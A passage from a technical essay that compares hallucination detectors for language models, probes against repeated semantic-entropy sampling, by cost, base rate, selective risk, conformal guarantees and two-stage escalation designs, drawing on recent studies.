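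The base-rate correction assumes that only the mix of right and wrong answers has changed, and that the wrong answers still resemble those in the probe's training data. Moving from trivia to medicine changes the answers themselves, so adjusting the base rate cannot reverse the loss in accuracy that Yao and colleagues measured on biomedical questions.

Cherif's results show that the base rate can dominate an F1 score. For each of six detectors, he chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. Thresholds chosen on Natural Questions, where 74% of the answers were hallucinated, gave an average F1 of 0.82 on that dataset but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge, where 2.5% were. Flagging every answer, which requires no detector, would have scored higher on Natural Questions, at 0.85, and about the same on ARC-Challenge, at 0.05.

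### With a fixed budget

Some deployers have a fixed budget for detection. At the prices above, a budget of $0.002 per answer pays for sampling on one answer in ten. If those answers are chosen at random, sampling catches 75% of the hallucinations among them, or 7.5% of all hallucinations. The same budget pays for running the probe on every answer, which catches 60%.

To catch as many hallucinations as the probe does, the deployer would have to use repeated sampling on 80% of its traffic, which would take eight times the budget. Here, the share of answers each detector checks matters far more than the 15-point accuracy gap.

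The probe also raises ten times as many false alarms, 90 per 1,000 answers against 9. It is still the better choice if a catch is worth more than about one and a half times the cost of handling a false alarm, which is also roughly the point at which the probe becomes worth running at all. If staff can check only 15 flags per 1,000 answers, the deployer should raise the probe's threshold to stay within that limit. The probe then picks the 15 most suspicious answers out of 1,000, whereas sampling picks from a random 100. Letting the probe choose which answers to sample would also use the samples more efficiently than choosing them at random.

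### Why AUROC cannot settle the choice

AUROC doesn't take into account the base rate or any of the costs. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls such measures "statistical abstractions not directly informative about clinical value". Vickers and colleagues ask what a doctor should do with a new test that has 10% higher specificity (fewer false alarms) but 5% lower sensitivity (the medical term for recall).

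The net-value formula gives an answer. If both changes are in percentage points and the tests cost the same, the new one is better when

B / A < 2·(1 − p) / p

At a base rate of 10%, the new test is better unless catching one more case is worth more than 18 extra false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold rises to 198. Which test is better can therefore differ between a hospital clinic and general screening.

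A detector with a higher AUROC can still be much worse at the threshold in use. Suppose detector X catches 60% of hallucinations at a false positive rate of 10%, and its recall then rises linearly to 100% as the false positive rate rises to 100%. Its AUROC is 0.75. Detector Y catches only 30% at a false positive rate of 10% but 95% at 40%, and its AUROC is 0.79. A deployer that can tolerate a false positive rate of 10% would do better with X, which catches twice as many hallucinations. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, Y becomes the better choice only when the benefit of catching a hallucination is more than about eight times the harm of a false alarm, which makes flagging 40% of correct answers acceptable.

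Comparing detectors on both AUROC and cost doesn't settle the matter either. Cherif plots one against the other and finds two detectors that no other beats on both. One is an entailment model that checks claims against evidence, which scores 0.584 without further runs of the model that answers the questions. The other, self-evaluation, scores about 10 points higher but needs five further runs. He recommends self-evaluation where quality matters most and the entailment model where money is short. But whether 10 points are worth five runs depends on p, A and B, which the plot doesn't include.

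AUROC is still useful early on for choosing a layer or discarding a probe that has learned nothing, provided the researcher computes it on fresh data. Vickers and colleagues describe a model fitted to 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, a tenth of whom have a disease. The model contains no information, but its AUROC on those same patients will typically be about 0.70. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B has 4,096 columns to fit, so r and f have to be measured on answers that were not used to train it.

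### When a free detector does harm

Even if c is zero, a detector loses money when its false alarms cost more than its catches are worth. This happens when the share of flags that are correct falls below A/(A + B), which is also the threshold for flagging a single answer. For the probe in the example to break even, a catch must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a false alarm costs at a base rate of 10%, and 16.5 times as much at 1%. If a pharmacist earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each false alarm, each one costs $5, so at the 1% base rate the free probe loses money unless each catch is worth more than $82.50.

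The formula also treats B as fixed, but it may not be. Staff who find that seventeen flags in eighteen are wrong have good reason to stop reading them carefully, which would reduce the benefit of a correct flag.

Missed hallucinations can also become more harmful if users take the lack of a flag to mean that an answer is right. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a probe that scores individual passages, warns that readers who see some passages highlighted may assume the rest have been checked. The risk is greatest for confidently wrong answers, where low uncertainty makes a false claim look safe. The paper advises designers to avoid any visual convention that suggests verification, but it did not test on users whether highlighting misleads them in this way.

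A detector can increase the number of missed hallucinations if users stop checking the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose careful users notice 70 of every 100 hallucinations without a detector and miss 30. If a deployer adds the probe, which flags 60, and users correct those but check nothing else, they miss 40. With sampling, which has a recall of 75%, they would miss 25. When users already check carefully, the difference in recall between the detectors can therefore determine whether adding one helps. Users who notice only 20% unaided would benefit from either.

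The experimental evidence on this effect is mostly indirect. In two studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined how people use explanations that come with an answer. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Visible signs of a problem therefore make people more careful, as a flag is meant to do. The result also implies that people trust a wrong answer more when it has no such signs, as when a model is confidently wrong and no detector flags it. However, the contradictions were part of the text, and a missing warning label may have a weaker effect.

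Highlighting can also either help or hurt. *HoT* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights made classification faster and easier, while poor ones made people less accurate. In *HoT*'s own experiment, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, some with the key facts highlighted and some without. The paper reports that highlights sped up checking. They marked supporting facts instead of suspected errors, so the experiment tested a different kind of cue. The added speed is not clearly a benefit, because a reader can check faster by looking only at the highlighted words.

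*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studied a situation closer to a deployer's. Its participants made decisions with the help of a language model and could follow links or search to verify its answers. Many did so even when they saw no uncertainty information, often because a model had misled them before. Among those who did see it, 12 people in the "relation" condition, 5 in the "output" condition and 4 in the "token" condition verified nothing. These differences suggest that the form of the display matters, but the display may not have reassured anyone, since some people would have skipped checking anyway.

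A general warning that the model makes mistakes does little to protect users from those mistakes. In a Boston University experiment reported by Scientific American, such a warning had no significant effect on how often people checked mathematical answers, and checking remained rare. Some participants said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an intervention that lowered people's general trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims on their reasoning. It also describes a study in which 77 people worked with a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false claims even after hesitating over them.

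These findings are also a reason not to flag every answer, because a warning on every answer is close to a general reminder. They also imply that flags on specific answers are more valuable and that false reassurance is harder to correct with a disclaimer.

A deployer can avoid part of the problem by not showing users the scores. If the system withholds doubtful answers or sends them to a colleague, users cannot draw conclusions from which text is marked. They may still trust the system more as they see fewer errors.

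If users see flags, the deployer can measure the effect by showing the flags to a random half of users, hiding them from the other half, and counting how many of the detector's misses each group notices. In the example with careful users, the probe misses 40 of every 100 hallucinations. It does more good than harm only if users who see the flags still notice at least a quarter of those 40.

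## Whether high stakes call for sampling

Critical uses seem to call for repeated sampling, because a wrong drug dose can kill, while a wrong film title only wastes a minute. Yarin Gal, senior author on the *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, took this view in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "In situations where reliability matters, computing semantic uncertainty is a small price to pay." *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* (2025) recommends the method as a practical safeguard in clinics, where it could flag unreliable answers for a person to check.

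The argument rests on three premises:

1. In a critical use, a missed error costs far more than the extra computation.
2. Sampling-based detectors catch more errors than probes do, on average.
3. A detector that is better on average is also better at the strict thresholds that critical uses need.

The argument for sampling is strongest for a deployer such as a hospital department that handles 300 questions a day, has no labelled answers and can wait a few seconds for each reply. At the $0.02 per question assumed earlier, sampling would cost the department $6 a day, the same as six minutes of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour. The cost of any serious error would far exceed the break-even value. Semantic entropy also needs no expert labels for training, and it avoids the loss of accuracy that Yao and colleagues measured when their probes were used on an unfamiliar topic.

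### What makes a use critical

A use can be critical because errors are expensive, because nobody can undo the action that follows, or because the answer cannot wait.

Where errors are expensive, the premise about cost is usually true. But a deployer who can afford ten samples can also afford a second model or some of an expert's time. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) spent the extra computation on several fine-tuned versions of one model. Their system commits to an answer only if every version gives it a higher probability than any version gives any alternative. On questions that came with a source passage, it was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy when both answered the same share of questions. It needs fine-tuning, which semantic entropy does not. Still, the result suggests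 that even when high stakes justify spending more, repeated sampling from one model may not be the best use of the money.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a payment, deleting records or giving an injection, so the check has to finish before the action starts. A short delay is usually acceptable, which leaves time for sampling and for a person to approve the action. A system that takes only a few such actions a day may not need a detector to choose which ones to review.

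A probe has the advantage when software must respond almost at once, as when it interprets an emergency call or warns a driver. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, consider methods that need 10 to 20 extra generations per question impractical for real-time use. Parallel sampling shortens the wait, but the software still has to finish the samples and group them. Even a sampling-based detector with high recall on a test set doesn't help if it flags an error after the listener has acted on it. A probe that reads the last token of the question can give its warning before the answer begins.

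A decision can be high-stakes, irreversible and urgent at the same time. During a resuscitation, a wrong drug dose can do serious harm and cannot be taken back, but the dose is needed immediately. The potential harm would favour sampling if there were time for it.

### How far sampling leads on average

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested the other two premises on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions rewritten as open-ended ones. They computed discrete semantic entropy from ten samples per question, using the same temperatures as Farquhar and colleagues.

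Their accuracy probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins. They trained it on 70% of the questions in each set, used 15% to choose thresholds and tested it on the remaining 15%. The table shows AUROC on the test questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | TriviaQA: probe | BioASQ: entropy | BioASQ: probe | MedicalQA: entropy | MedicalQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
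| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.648 | 0.671 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.701 | 0.755 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.569 |
| Average | 0.826 | 0.801 | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.659 |

On average, semantic entropy led the probe by 2.5 points on TriviaQA and by about 4 on each of the medical sets, but results varied by model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy led on Llama and Ministral, trailed on Qwen, and tied on Gemma. With only 150 test questions per set, most of these scores have a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though the 20-point lead on Ministral's MedicalQA answers is too large for that.

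The probe had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of questions as the test, but it had only 700 labelled examples and no access to the answer. So the premise that sampling catches more errors is roughly right for short questions to small models, but a deployer can't assume it holds for its own model. The premise was wrong for the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, where even their linear probe had much higher recall than their version of semantic entropy.

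### Why a better average can fail at a strict threshold

In critical uses, a system can reduce errors through selective prediction, answering only when its risk score is at or below a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 30%. If it instead answers only the 60 questions with the lowest risk scores and gets 6 wrong, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 10%.

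The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. High-stakes uses depend on the part of the curve where risk is low.

Semantic entropy can't rank the answers it scores as safest. When all ten samples have the same meaning, the entropy is exactly 0, so no threshold can separate these answers from one another. Using token probabilities doesn't help, because a single group always has a probability of 1 after rescaling.

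Suppose all ten samples agree on 600 of 1,000 questions, and 72 of those 600 answers, or 12%, are wrong. Under the strictest usable threshold, which requires all ten samples to agree, the system answers all 600, so selective risk is 12%. Answering only a random 300 of them would halve coverage, and about 12% of the answers would still be wrong.

The detector's AUROC can still be high. If the other 400 questions have 228 wrong answers and semantic entropy ranks all of them above the 172 correct ones, its AUROC over all 1,000 questions is 0.85. A deployer could not tell from that figure that a 5% target is out of reach.

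A probe can give the 600 tied answers different scores. If it rejected 150 of them, including 48 of the 72 wrong ones, selective risk would fall to 5.3% (24 wrong answers among the remaining 450).

Drawing more samples separates only some of the answers tied at an entropy of 0. If the model contradicts an answer in 5% of samples, ten samples will all agree 60% of the time, but fifty will do so only 8% of the time. An answer that the model never contradicts has an entropy of 0 however many samples the deployer draws.

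A lenient threshold can make sampling less reliable. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a filter that draws 15 answers to each question about a medical image and discards questions whose entropy is above either a half or a quarter of the maximum, depending on the setting. Both settings keep every question on which the samples agree. Even the stricter setting would narrowly keep a question with nine answers of one meaning and six of another.

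Phillips and colleagues found the expected ties in Qwen's answers to TriviaQA. A large share of questions had an entropy at or near 0, including some that the model got wrong. They call these wrong answers "confidently wrong". The accuracy probe gave the tied questions a range of scores, and it often gave wrong answers higher risk scores than right ones.

Ties probably also explain Phillips and colleagues' results for Ministral on BioASQ. None of the entropy-based methods could bring selective risk below 15% without abstaining on nearly every question. When the researchers chose a threshold for a strict target, the share of wrong answers on the test questions stayed well above it. Methods that included the accuracy probe reached lower risk and came closer to the targets.

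### What combining the two signals adds

To combine the signals, Phillips and colleagues trained a second logistic regression on the uncertainty score and the accuracy probe's score. They measured how far the actual selective risk was from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. The table gives this average miss in percentage points, along with AUROC. The figures for the combinations are averages of the paper's results for the four models.

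| Test set | Measure | Semantic entropy | Accuracy probe | Semantic entropy + accuracy probe | Semantic entropy probe + accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | Average miss | 8.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| BioASQ | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ | Average miss | 10.9 | 21.5 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| MedicalQA | AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
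| MedicalQA | Average miss | 41.1 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the signals generally improves on entropy alone, with MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Their tables support this for the entropy-based scores that take less compute. For sampled semantic entropy, adding the probe helps on average only on TriviaQA, and most of that reduction in the average miss comes from one model, Gemma, whose average miss fell from 21.5 points to 5.7. On BioASQ, adding the probe made the average miss larger, mainly because of Qwen. Even for Ministral on BioASQ, the example the paper illustrates, the average miss fell only from 7.1 points to 6.1.

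The training procedure may explain some of this. Phillips and colleagues trained the combination on the same answers as the accuracy probe. A probe with thousands of inputs and 700 training examples performs better on those examples than on new ones, so the combination may give the probe too much weight. The researchers acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

The MedicalQA figures are harder to interpret because the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, so the system often had to abstain on every question to meet a target. When it did, the calculation used the error rate the model would have had if it had answered them all. A large miss on MedicalQA can therefore mean that the system answered no questions, which is useless but not dangerous.

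Phillips and colleagues also write that their gains require no inference beyond a single forward pass. This holds for the combination of two probes, which needs no sampling when in use and roughly matched semantic entropy on TriviaQA but not on the medical sets. It can't hold for the combination with sampled entropy, which needs ten more answers per question and software to group them.

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to tell right from wrong among a model's confident answers without a trained probe. The method randomly switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and measures how much the predictions change. On questions with a source passage, applying this signal to confident answers roughly halved the errors that a confidence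 filter let through. On trivia answered from memory, it did no better than the answer's own probability. The method needs only one generated answer, but scoring that answer requires running the model's upper layers 40 times.

### What a guarantee requires

A deployer in a critical field may want a guaranteed limit on selective risk, which conformal risk control offers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The deployer collects labelled answers and tries a range of thresholds. For each threshold, the deployer counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true error rate. The deployer then uses the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target. This keeps the risk within the target with a chosen confidence, such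 as 95%, whichever detector supplies the scores.

Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled answers. For a threshold fixed in advance, 29 accepted answers with no errors are enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 10%. A limit of 1% takes 299 error-free answers, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. So a hospital that chose semantic entropy to avoid expert labels would still need them to certify a low error rate.

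The guarantee also does not improve the detector. In the example with 12% errors among the tied answers, a deployer with enough labels and a target error rate of 5% would find no acceptable threshold, so the system would satisfy the guarantee by answering no questions.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a limit that applies even to a perfect detector. If a model gets a share μ of questions wrong and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

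(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. A perfect detector would let the system give every correct answer, a share of 1 − μ, and add wrong ones until they made up α of the total. Coverage would then be (1 − μ) / (1 − α), and abstention is the rest. For Ministral on BioASQ, where 49.7% of answers were wrong, a 15% target requires abstaining on at least 41% of the questions. For Gemma on MedicalQA, with 82.7% wrong, it requires 80%. In such cases a better model would help more than any detector.

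Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, risk score and target. A score based on agreement among ten samples had the best AUROC on seven of the eight datasets, although he didn't compare it with a probe. On NQ Open, where the models got 80% of the questions wrong on average, he couldn't certify even a 20% target with any score. Certification was reliable when it was possible. Across five random splits of the data, one certified threshold in several hundred exceeded its target on the test questions.

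That reliability depends on the calibration questions being exchangeable with future ones, as if both sets had been drawn at random from the same pool. Kotte broke this condition by calibrating on one dataset and testing on another, where the models were wrong far more often than the 10% target allowed. Selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A stricter method that monitored errors as it went stayed within the target in all 16 cases, but it must be given the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined to answer.

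The guarantee covers average risk, so one group can still have a high error rate. If a tenth of a hospital's answers concerned rare drugs, it could meet a 5% overall target with error rates of 2% on common drugs and 32% on rare ones. Salem and colleagues found that ordinary conformal risk control exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed. Setting a separate threshold for each group eliminated the observed violations on one set of science questions for two of the three models. It also lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

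### Errors the model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues measured how well detectors handle confidently wrong answers. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. For each model and question set, they built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only errors that varied across samples. The table shows the range of AUROC across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, which covers science.

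| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

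Semantic entropy falls to around chance partly because the test includes only wrong answers on which all the samples agreed. The probes' scores, which are more informative, also fell but still separated many repeated errors from correct answers. However, Tan and colleagues trained each probe on the kind of error it would face. A deployer's probe would learn from a mixture of errors and might do worse.

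An alternative to repeated sampling is to use the probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no extra computation. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this rarely caught consistently wrong answers, although *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that it could in principle do so when the model gives the answer low probability.

Sampling may miss a larger share of errors in larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary across samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors that vary and 60 that don't, and a larger one makes 60 of each. Even if sampling caught every error that varies, its recall would fall from 83% to 50%. The models studied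 date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the pattern undermines the idea that sampling becomes the safe choice as models improve.

A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen 2.5 14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the answer to a second model and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. This takes one extra forward pass. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to about 0.84, and a 70-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.88.

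Even at 0.88, a threshold that accepts most correct answers would also let through many repeated errors. A deployer who can't accept that needs evidence from outside the models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends layered safeguards that include basing answers on a pre-approved set of sources, so that the system can refuse when the sources contain no evidence. A reviewer can then check a dose against the cited passage instead of relying on memory. This check is necessary because a model can misreport its source, as GPT-4 did in 9% of its answers in RAGTruth. When the sources are out of date or don't cover an unusual case, someone with the relevant expertise has to decide.

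## Using the probe to decide when to sample

A deployer can combine the two detectors through escalation, which means running the one that needs more compute only on answers selected by the other. The probe scores every answer, and the system draws repeated samples only where they are likely to change the decision.

If the probe costs c_p per answer, sampling costs c_s, and the system escalates a share e of the answers, the expected cost per answer is

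C = c_p + e · c_s

When the probe selects which answers to escalate, the fraction escalated is e = p·r + (1 − p)·f, where p is the base rate and r and f are the probe's recall and false positive rate at the escalation threshold. Most answers are usually correct, so e depends largely on f. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the system escalates 26% of answers at a base rate of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, it still escalates about 21%, although there are only a tenth as many errors.

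### Ways to combine the detectors

In the simplest design, the system runs repeated sampling on every answer the probe flags and warns the user only if sampling flags the answer too. The probe can have a low threshold for flagging answers, because sampling will clear many of its false alarms.

A system can also put two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts answers below the lower threshold, flags answers above the upper one, and draws more samples only for those in between, since sampling is useful only if it could change the decision.

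The costs determine where the band lies. Assume that a caught hallucination is worth $5, a false alarm costs $0.50 and ten samples cost $0.02, and that sampling has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% on every answer. Let q be the probability that an answer is wrong, according to a well-calibrated probe. Without samples, the deployer would flag the answer if q were above 9%. Below 9%, sampling brings extra catches and extra false alarms, and it is worth its price if

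3.75q − 0.05(1 − q) > 0.02

which holds when q is above 1.8%. Above 9%, the system would otherwise flag the answer, so sampling avoids false alarms but lets some errors through. It is worth its price if

0.45(1 − q) − 1.25q > 0.02

which holds when q is below 25%. The band therefore runs from about 2% to 25%. An answer with a 50% chance of being wrong is in the middle of the probe's scale, but sampling it would waste money, because it would still have a 22% chance of being wrong if sampling cleared it. If the model reasons at length and ten samples cost $0.50, no answer is worth sampling.

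Another option is to decide by type of request, whatever the probe's score. A hospital might use sampling for every question about a drug dose and for none about visiting hours. If 5% of its questions are about doses, this takes 5% of the compute needed to use sampling for every question, and dose answers are still checked when the probe flags nothing. The type of request can also indicate which detector is likely to be more accurate. So far, sampling has done better on short questions about topics outside the probe's training data, and probes have done better on answers several paragraphs long. Routing works only if the system recognises the type, which is hard when somebody asks about a dose in the middle of a message about something else.

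Finally, the system can merge the two scores, for instance by averaging them or by training a small classifier on both. This can improve accuracy, but it saves no compute because it requires samples for every answer. The improvement isn't assured, since the combination that Phillips and colleagues tested helped on trivia but not, on average, on medical questions. A compromise that uses less compute is to merge the scores only inside the band, where the system already has both.

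### A worked case

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, 1,000 are wrong. The probe has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% at a strict threshold, and 80% and 20% at a lenient one. Sampling again has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 10%. We assume for now that the detectors err independently, so sampling catches 75% of the wrong answers whether or not the probe flagged them.

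The lenient probe flags 800 wrong answers and 1,800 correct ones. Repeated sampling on those 2,600 answers still flags 600 of the wrong ones and 180 of the correct ones, using 26% of the compute needed to sample everything. The table compares this approach with the alternatives.

| Design | Answers sampled | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probe alone | 0 | 600 | 900 | $0 |
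| Lenient probe alone | 0 | 800 | 1,800 | $0 |
| Sample what the lenient probe flags | 2,600 | 600 | 180 | $52 |
| Sample only between the two thresholds | 1,100 | 750 | 990 | $22 |
| Flag if the strict probe or sampling does | 8,500 | 900 | 1,710 | $170 |
| Sample everything, ignore the probe | 10,000 | 750 | 900 | $200 |

Sampling the answers that the lenient probe flags catches no more errors than using the strict probe alone. The $52 avoids 720 false alarms at about 7 cents each, which is a good price if a person has to look at every flag. Sampling only the band catches as many errors as sampling everything, at 11% of the cost but with 90 more false alarms.

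If each false alarm costs $0.50, confirming the lenient probe's flags has the highest net value of these designs when a catch is worth between about $0.24 and $2.50. The band is best between about $2.50 and $3.40, and flagging whatever either detector flags is best above that. Sampling everything and ignoring the probe is never best in this example.

Real detectors don't err independently, so the results depend heavily on how much their catches overlap. Sampling alone would catch 750 of the 1,000 errors, and the lenient probe passes 800 of them on to sampling, so the number that both catch can be anything from 550 to 750. Sampling can confirm anywhere from 0 to 900 of the probe's false alarms.

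A semantic entropy probe would probably fall near the top of both ranges, because it is trained to predict the sampling result. Escalating to sampling would then lose few correctly detected hallucinations, but sampling would also clear few of the probe's false alarms.

With an accuracy probe, the number of errors caught can fall to the bottom of the range. If the probe catches all 250 errors that sampling misses, such as confidently wrong answers, sampling will clear every one of them and confirm only the other 550 errors the probe caught. For such a pair, it is better to flag an answer when either detector does. With the lenient threshold, the two would together catch all 1,000 errors, but with at least 1,800 false alarms.

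The lenient probe also misses 200 errors, which make up 2.7% of the 7,400 answers it passes. These errors never reach sampling, so even a perfect second stage could catch no more than 800. If the probe and sampling err independently, another 200 errors are among the 1,820 answers that sampling clears. That 11% error rate is slightly higher than the rate for all answers, so labelling the cleared answers "double-checked" would mislead users.

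### Experiments with two stages

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a middle band using sampling as the first stage and another language model, the verifier, as the second. They began by estimating how well a detector could do with only the model's own samples. To do this, they trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict hallucinations from the entailment scores between ten samples. The best existing method in each setting came close to this estimated limit, so further gains would need information beyond the samples.

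Their algorithm has three steps:

1. The system draws ten answers from the monitored model at temperature 1. An entailment model scores every pair from 0 to 1, and the self-consistency score is 1 minus the average, so a high score means disagreement.
2. If the score is below a threshold t₁, the system accepts the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, the system flags the answer.
3. Otherwise, the system draws ten answers from the verifier and computes the same kind of score between the two models' answers. It accepts the answer if this score is below a third threshold, t₂, and flags it if not.

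The deployer decides what share of questions may go to the verifier and sets t* so that this share falls between t₁ and t*. Xue and colleagues chose t₁ and t₂ using 400 labelled questions, and the thresholds worked almost as well on other questions from the same dataset.

They tested 20 pairs of models on three question sets. The table gives the results with Llama 3 70B as the verifier. It shows what share of questions had to be sent to it to achieve a given fraction of the largest possible gain in AUROC.

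| Question set | 70% of the gain | 90% of the gain | 95% of the gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 0.10 |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% | 0.07 |

Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls, a modest saving for what Xue and colleagues describe as high performance with very little computation. Total computation falls by even less, because every question needs ten samples before the verifier runs. If the two models are the same size, skipping 28% of the verifier calls reduces the total by 14%.

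With a verifier weaker than the monitored model, AUROC also rose at first as the verifier was used on more questions, but then fell, probably because the verifier's score replaces the self-consistency score instead of adding to it.

The same design, including the way of setting the thresholds, could be used with a probe, but the savings would differ. A probe takes almost no compute, so every answer outside the band would save all the compute needed for its samples. If sampling still had to cover 72% to 86.5% of questions, the deployer would save 13.5% to 28% of the compute used for detection. These results don't show whether a probe would need so wide a band. They suggest that the second stage should add information the first one lacks, which sampling does after an accuracy probe but hardly does after a semantic entropy probe.

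*Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that needs little compute to decide when to sample, though its aim is to improve answers rather than to warn about wrong ones. A model first answers a multiple-choice question once, writing out its reasoning. A small neural network then takes as input 32 features of each sentence, such as the probabilities of the answer choices at that point and the number of hedging words, and estimates whether the answer is right. If the network estimates that the answer is probably wrong, the system samples up to ten reasoning traces and takes a vote.

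This approach used 72% fewer tokens than always sampling ten traces, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It also used 37% fewer tokens than a method that stops sampling once enough traces agree. So a first check that takes little compute can save tokens even when the sampling that follows is already efficient.

The network was trained on one set of medical questions and worked on three other question sets without retraining. But the best threshold on its estimate ranged from 0.20 for mathematics to 0.80 for a general knowledge test, and Xiong and colleagues needed 500 labelled questions from each set to find it. A deployer who kept the medical threshold of 0.65 everywhere would have sampled too much on some topics and too little on others.

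*Grounding Probes* compares escalation with merging, using its observer probe and the span detector LettuceDetect. Merging the two scores in a weighted average, with 45% of the weight on LettuceDetect, gave an F1 of 0.820, compared with 0.792 for LettuceDetect alone and 0.763 for the larger probe alone. The researchers chose that weight using the test answers, and equal weights gave an F1 of 0.804. They rejected escalation, in which only uncertain answers go to the probe and its score replaces LettuceDetect's, because it lowered the F1 and better thresholds could not fix this.

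Replacing a score discards whatever the first detector found, so the replacement itself may cause the damage. Merging was practical in that case because both detectors take a fraction of a second. When one detector needs ten samples, merging the scores only inside a band keeps that information with less computation than merging them everywhere.

### Varying the number of samples

Escalation determines which answers to sample. Adaptive sampling determines how many samples each of them gets, so the two can work together.

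*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by researchers at Spotify, treats semantic entropy as an unknown quantity and updates a belief about it after every sample. Suppose there are K possible meanings, and the samples so far have produced them c₁ to c_K times. The belief about their probabilities is then a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, with parameters

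α + c₁, α + c₂, …, α + c_K

where α sets the strength of the starting belief. Because K is unknown, the method averages over several values, weighted by how often each occurred in a separate training set. The result is a mean, which serves as the estimate of the entropy h, and a variance, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The system stops sampling when

Var[h] < γ

where γ is a limit the deployer chooses. The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, in both the text and the algorithm, which would stop the sampling while the estimate was still uncertain. Its explanation that a larger γ requires fewer samples fits only the version given here.

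With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimated entropy is 0.46 nats after two samples that agree and 0.25 after ten. Ordinary discrete semantic entropy would be 0 in both cases, so it wouldn't reflect the stronger evidence from ten samples.

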